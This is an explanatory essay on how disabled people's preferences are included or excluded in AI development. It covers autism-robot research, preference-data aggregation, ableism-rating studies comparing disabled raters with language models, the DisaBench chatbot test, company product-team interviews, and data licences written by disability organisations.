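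EDF got less into the text, but its clause has legal force. From December 2027, a provider that breaks Article 16 will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. EDF could propose detailed requirements in Europe based on the Canadian standard, which an EDF officer helped to write. Canada has already borrowed from Europe by adopting the European standard EN 301 549 and building its accessibility clauses on it.

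## Whose preferences enter AI systems through data, testing and product teams

Even where the law requires accessibility, developers make most of the decisions about how an AI system behaves. Preferences reach a system by four main routes, and different people control each one:

- The objective is what the developer wants the system to achieve. Researchers, managers or funders usually choose it before anyone outside sees a prototype.
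- The data are the examples from which the system learns. They include preference data, meaning people's recorded choices between outputs or designs. The development team decides whom to recruit and what to ask them.
- Tests can stop a release if somebody has the authority to act on a failure. In a large company, that is usually a senior manager.
- The paying customer influences which products are worth building, and is often not the person the system affects.

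A disabled job applicant may be ranked by software that they had no say in developing or buying. The employer pays for the software and wants people like its successful staff. The developer trains it on past hiring decisions, and the developer's managers approve its release.

### Robots designed for autistic people

Disabled people have the least influence over a product when somebody else has already chosen its purpose. Research on robots for autistic people is an example. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reviewed 142 papers published from 2016 to 2022. In nearly 90 per cent of them, autistic people had no input into the design. In 17.7 per cent, the researchers did not consider autistic people's views at any stage and consulted only people such as therapists, carers and special-education teachers.

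Most of the robots were for therapy, diagnosis or training in social skills. In 122 of the papers, the researchers expected autistic people to do all the adapting when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstood each other. Only 13.9 per cent of the studies used robots without human features, although earlier research had found that autistic children preferred such robots.

*Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 earlier reviews of research on autism robots and found that the field's main aim was to make autistic people behave more like everyone else. It compared this aim with a survey in which autistic people in Scotland ranked 25 research topics. Mental health and well-being came first, and treatments and interventions came 24th. A researcher could therefore ask autistic children which robot they liked best and still be working on a low priority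 for autistic adults.

The ranking comes from one survey in one country, and its category of treatments and interventions was broad. Rizvi acknowledges that some autistic adults want to develop their social skills. Many of the robots were for children, some of whom may speak very little, so parents and therapists have useful knowledge, but that does not explain why so few researchers asked autistic adults as well.

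Autistic people's involvement in other technology is also patchy. *How are Autistic People Involved in the Design of Extended Reality Technologies?* covers 20 studies, and in about a third of them the researchers relied entirely on other people, such as parents and teachers. In *Involvement of Autistic Adults in the Participatory Design of Technology*, Maye and Brodersen Hansen (2025) looked only for projects that included autistic adults in design, and found 11. The evidence was mixed on whether autistic people's experience had guided the choice of topic and technology.

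*Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) shows both progress and its limits. An autistic researcher helped to plan the project's 90-minute online design session, but the five autistic adults who took part were all male and unpaid, and the robots' purpose was still to train autistic people in social cognition.

### How pooled choices hide a small group

Developers often collect preference data by showing people two options and recording which one they choose. In an invented example, raters compare two designs for a robotaxi's controls. Design A is a touchscreen, and design B adds buttons that people can find by touch. Ninety-eight per cent of raters can use both designs and choose A 60 per cent of the time. The other 2 per cent are blind and always choose B because they cannot use A. Design A therefore receives 58.8 per cent of all choices (0.98 ×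 0.60).

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning such choices into scores, assumes that the chance of someone choosing A depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A's score minus B's is d, the chance is 1/(1 + e^−d). For these data, the fitted gap is ln(0.588/0.412), or about 0.36 in A's favour. Without the blind raters it would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fact that 2 per cent of people cannot use design A therefore reduces its lead by only about 0.05, and software that picks the higher score will choose it.

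The model gets this wrong because each answer records which option the rater chose but not how much the choice mattered to them. The data would be identical if the 2 per cent could use both designs but disliked the colour of A. A much larger group could lose too. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that 16 per cent of people have a significant disability. If 16 per cent of raters always chose B and everyone else still chose A 60 per cent of the time, A would win with 50.4 per cent.

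One remedy is reweighting, which means giving some people's answers more weight than others'. To reverse the result in the original example, each blind rater would have to count for more than 9.8 other raters. If the majority chose A 70 per cent of the time instead of 60, that figure would rise to 19.6. The weight needed depends on how often the majority chooses A, even when the harm to blind passengers stays the same. Reweighting is better for correcting a sample, for instance if blind people are 2 per cent of passengers but only 0.5 per cent of raters.

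Developers can also fit a separate model for each group. The blind raters' model would overwhelmingly choose B. Separate models work well for things each person can have their own version of, such as app settings, but not for things people share, such as the floor of a car. They also require people to disclose a disability, and a group that makes up 2 per cent of 1,000 raters has only 20 people.

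A minimum requirement deals with exclusion more directly. The developer first rejects any design that some people cannot use, then uses preferences to choose among the rest. In the example, the developer would have to drop A or add buttons to it, no matter how few raters were blind. The ADA's rule for new buses works in much the same way.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as exclusion, and meeting the requirement may cost other customers money. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* endorses a principle that developers should not deploy algorithms that put part of the population at risk. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every algorithm, because most put somebody at some risk. A workable requirement has to name particular barriers or harms. For milder disadvantages, developers would still have to weigh one group's preferences against another's.

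### Whose judgement of harm counts

Preferences also enter a system when people label examples as harmful or harmless. Ableism (prejudice or discrimination against disabled people) is hard to label because it can sound friendly. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 comments, 175 of them ableist, mostly from social media. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to score the comments out of 10 for toxicity and ableism. They gave the same comments to four language models and three toxicity filters, which websites use to find abusive posts. The table gives the average scores.

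| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Three toxicity filters | 3.34 to 4.03 | – | – |

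The filters did worst, but the language models also made mistakes, scoring some comments too low and others too high. One comment praised a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see". Disabled raters gave it 8.4 for toxicity and Gemini gave it 2.6. Another comment pointed out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters gave this comment 1.3 for ableism and Claude gave it 6.6. A website that relied on such scores might leave an insult up or delete a complaint about one, depending on which model it used. Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations, and one described them as "condemnation with no explanation".

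These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The gap of about one point between disabled and non-disabled people's ratings is likely to matter for longer, because a developer that recruits raters without asking about disability will get mostly non-disabled people's judgements. The study itself had too few disabled raters, six or seven per comment on average, to show how people with different disabilities disagree.

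*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found that four language models recognised words connected with autism but often missed hostile meanings. Human annotators did better because they considered the context and who was speaking. Nationality and language matter too. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) extended the comparison to eight models and added 45 disabled raters in India to 130 in the United States. Kim and colleagues note that "handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive in English.

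Kim and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, gave disabled people more control over the team's test of chatbots. They held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people, recruited through an employee network. When the team drew up its categories of harm, disabled contributors could in effect veto any they did not consider meaningful. The final test has 175 questions, many of them about ordinary tasks, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. One chatbot answer to such a question was to touch the hot pan.

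The team collected 525 answers from three models and had two annotators judge each one. The annotators had experience of disability between them, but none had experience of deafness. They agreed that 67 answers were harmful but disagreed about 143. A fifth person settled the disputes and judged 57 of them harmful, which brought the total to 124, or 23.6 per cent of all answers. The share would have been 12.8 per cent if every disputed answer had counted as safe, and 40 per cent if every one had counted as harmful. The result therefore depended heavily on the fifth person, who was an expert in making AI systems fail but had no experience of disability. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this person noticed fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own disability matched the question.

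Automated checks would have been a poor substitute, since a toxicity filter caught 1 per cent of the harmful answers and a hate-speech filter caught 2 per cent. But *DisaBench* has no pass mark, and even a good test changes a product only if someone is willing to delay the release over a bad result.

### Inside one company's product teams

In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) looked at who has that authority. They interviewed 25 people who worked on generative AI at a large technology company, chosen from 81 volunteers to cover a range of jobs and products. Seven were disabled, 16 were not and two preferred not to say. The researchers do not name the company, but all six worked there and five list Google as their affiliation.

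A design manager said the company aimed for about 10 per cent of participants in its user studies to be disabled. In a study of 20 people, that means two people with any kind of disability. If one in 20 disabled recruits used a power wheelchair, the company would need ten such studies, on average, to include one power-wheelchair user. The company had also cut its screening to three questions, which the manager called "not exhaustive at all". This made it hard to find people with a particular impairment. One team whose image generator drew people with limb differences badly could not find a group of colleagues with artificial limbs to help.

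Rules meant to protect disabled people sometimes kept them out of research. One researcher wanted to study staff who used assistive technology, but approval took so long that the team moved on to other priorities.

Companies can also exclude disabled people from data they already have. A data scientist analysing speech recordings found some unintelligible. A colleague thought they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this or had a plan for using the recordings, so the data scientist left them out. Another interviewee pointed out that people who cannot use a voice product also cannot use it to send feedback, so the developers may never learn about their problems.

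The company checked products in two ways. Its accessibility rules set minimum requirements for things like captions and screen readers, but they were written for ordinary apps and websites. A separate "responsible AI" review looked for bias and other harms, mainly by race and gender. Several interviewees said it often neglected disability. A safety analyst admitted that reviewers had not asked whether some recent products worked with a screen reader, "which is a gap".

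Senior leaders could grant exceptions to both sets of rules, so executives had the final say on releasing an inaccessible product. Disabled testers could only advise, much like members of the robotaxi companies' advisory networks. Determined employees still made a difference. One manager found that a new AI product had no accessibility plan, so she added the requirement and recruited people to test it. She did this unofficially for six months, until the company created a formal role. Disabled employees also pressed for accessibility to be part of company-wide goals.

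This evidence all comes from one company. The researchers usually spoke to only one member of a team, so they could not check the accounts against each other. People who are frustrated about accessibility may also have been more likely to volunteer. One participant said she had signed up to make it "super clear that we need to do better here".

### Who pays

A research manager at the company said every accessibility project came back to the same question: "Who's paying for the UX study, the resources, the data". Hardware and software teams passed problems back and forth for the same reason. When one team builds an AI model and another puts it into a product for an outside customer, each can reasonably think someone else should pay to fix a problem.

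Executives were more interested in features with a "curb cut effect", named after the dropped kerbs that cities built for wheelchair users and that also help people with pushchairs. The effect is a good argument for captions, which many people use, but a much weaker one for features that few other customers want, such as equipment that fastens a wheelchair in a robotaxi.

The problem is worse when the people affected are not customers. Passengers pay for a robotaxi, but its detection errors are most dangerous to pedestrians. Employers pay for hiring software, and a rejected applicant cannot choose a different product. The Access Board's federal purchasing standards can give software companies a commercial reason to make accessible products.

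### Three organisations write their own data licences

Disability organisations can gain more control over data by owning it. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments. People with these conditions had fared worse than people with other disabilities in a review of images generated from 662 prompts. Each organisation put together 400 photographs that showed its members as they wanted AI systems to portray them, then wrote a licence to control how others could use the pictures.

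The researchers interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes and taught the three leads about copyright and data in a joint online class. Each lead then spent an hour writing a licence, starting from one of two standard Creative Commons texts. One gives up all rights, and the other, called "share-alike", requires users to credit the owner and release any altered version on the same terms. The leads could add permitted uses, bans and statements of values.

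All three chose share-alike, but they added different terms. A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments banned any alteration of its pictures. Many of its members are children, and it knew of photographs of disabled people being turned into jokes online. The second organisation allowed most uses, including AI development, but banned surveillance and discriminatory profiling.

The third organisation, which represents people with dwarfism, banned use by the media and by for-profit companies. It also banned use by the entertainment industry, including wrestling and circus acts, and by the pharmaceutical industry, including medical research. The reason given in its licence is that "we do not wish to be altered or changed". Some people with dwarfism may welcome medical research, so an organisation that controls data still has to decide whose preferences it represents. In this case,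 the project leads made the final decisions about what went into the datasets and wrote the licences.

The leads doubted that anyone would obey the licences. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them. None of the organisations has much money to search for misuse or go to court. Some of the added terms also contradict the standard share-alike licence, which allows people to alter the pictures and use them commercially. A company that recognised the licence's name might not notice the added bans.

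Choksi and colleagues present licensing as only one part of the protection that communities need. They worked with three organisations and did not follow up to see who used the pictures or how. They also taught the class and guided the writing, so they may have influenced the choices. The project paid the organisations for their time and asked them to publish their pictures openly, so the licences dealt with how to share them, not whether to. Three of the five authors work for Microsoft, which develops AI. 400 pictures would have little effect on an image generator that learns from many millions, though they could be useful for adjusting or testing one.

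### Small samples, privacy and conflicting needs

Developers have some good reasons for not involving disabled people more. People with a particular combination of needs can be hard to find, and researchers do not want to burden the same few volunteers repeatedly. But a small group can reveal a barrier even if it cannot show how common it is. If a fault stops one in five disabled users, two testers would both miss it 64 per cent of the time, while ten would all miss it only about 11 per cent of the time. A large company could realistically recruit ten testers, though comparing the experiences of blind, deaf and autistic users would take many more.

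The conflict between collecting disability data and protecting privacy is harder to resolve. The accessibility researchers who advised the White House warned that once someone's disability information has leaked, the company cannot get it back. Protecting privacy also makes research harder to check. Kim and colleagues did not publish their annotators' individual judgements, so outsiders cannot examine where the annotators disagreed. For many products, a company could reduce the risk by asking what people can do, such as read a screen or press a button, instead of asking for a diagnosis.

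Needs can also conflict. One team in Moharana and colleagues' study was developing software to describe pictures to blind people. A safety filter blocked descriptions of pornographic pictures that sighted people could see. A safety analyst thought equal access should come first, even though this went against the company's responsible AI policy. Disabled people can also need different things from a chatbot, as they do from a driverless car. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that very long answers can overload people who process text differently. Somebody has to choose the default settings, even if users can change them.

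Some developers have changed their products after listening to disabled people, as with the Michigan engineers' lighter docking parts and Waymo's pick-up sounds. Hundt and colleagues describe a rarer case, in which researchers developing AI to recognise emotions ended their experiment after autistic people responded badly to it. Because it was a research project, the team could stop without withdrawing a product that customers had bought.
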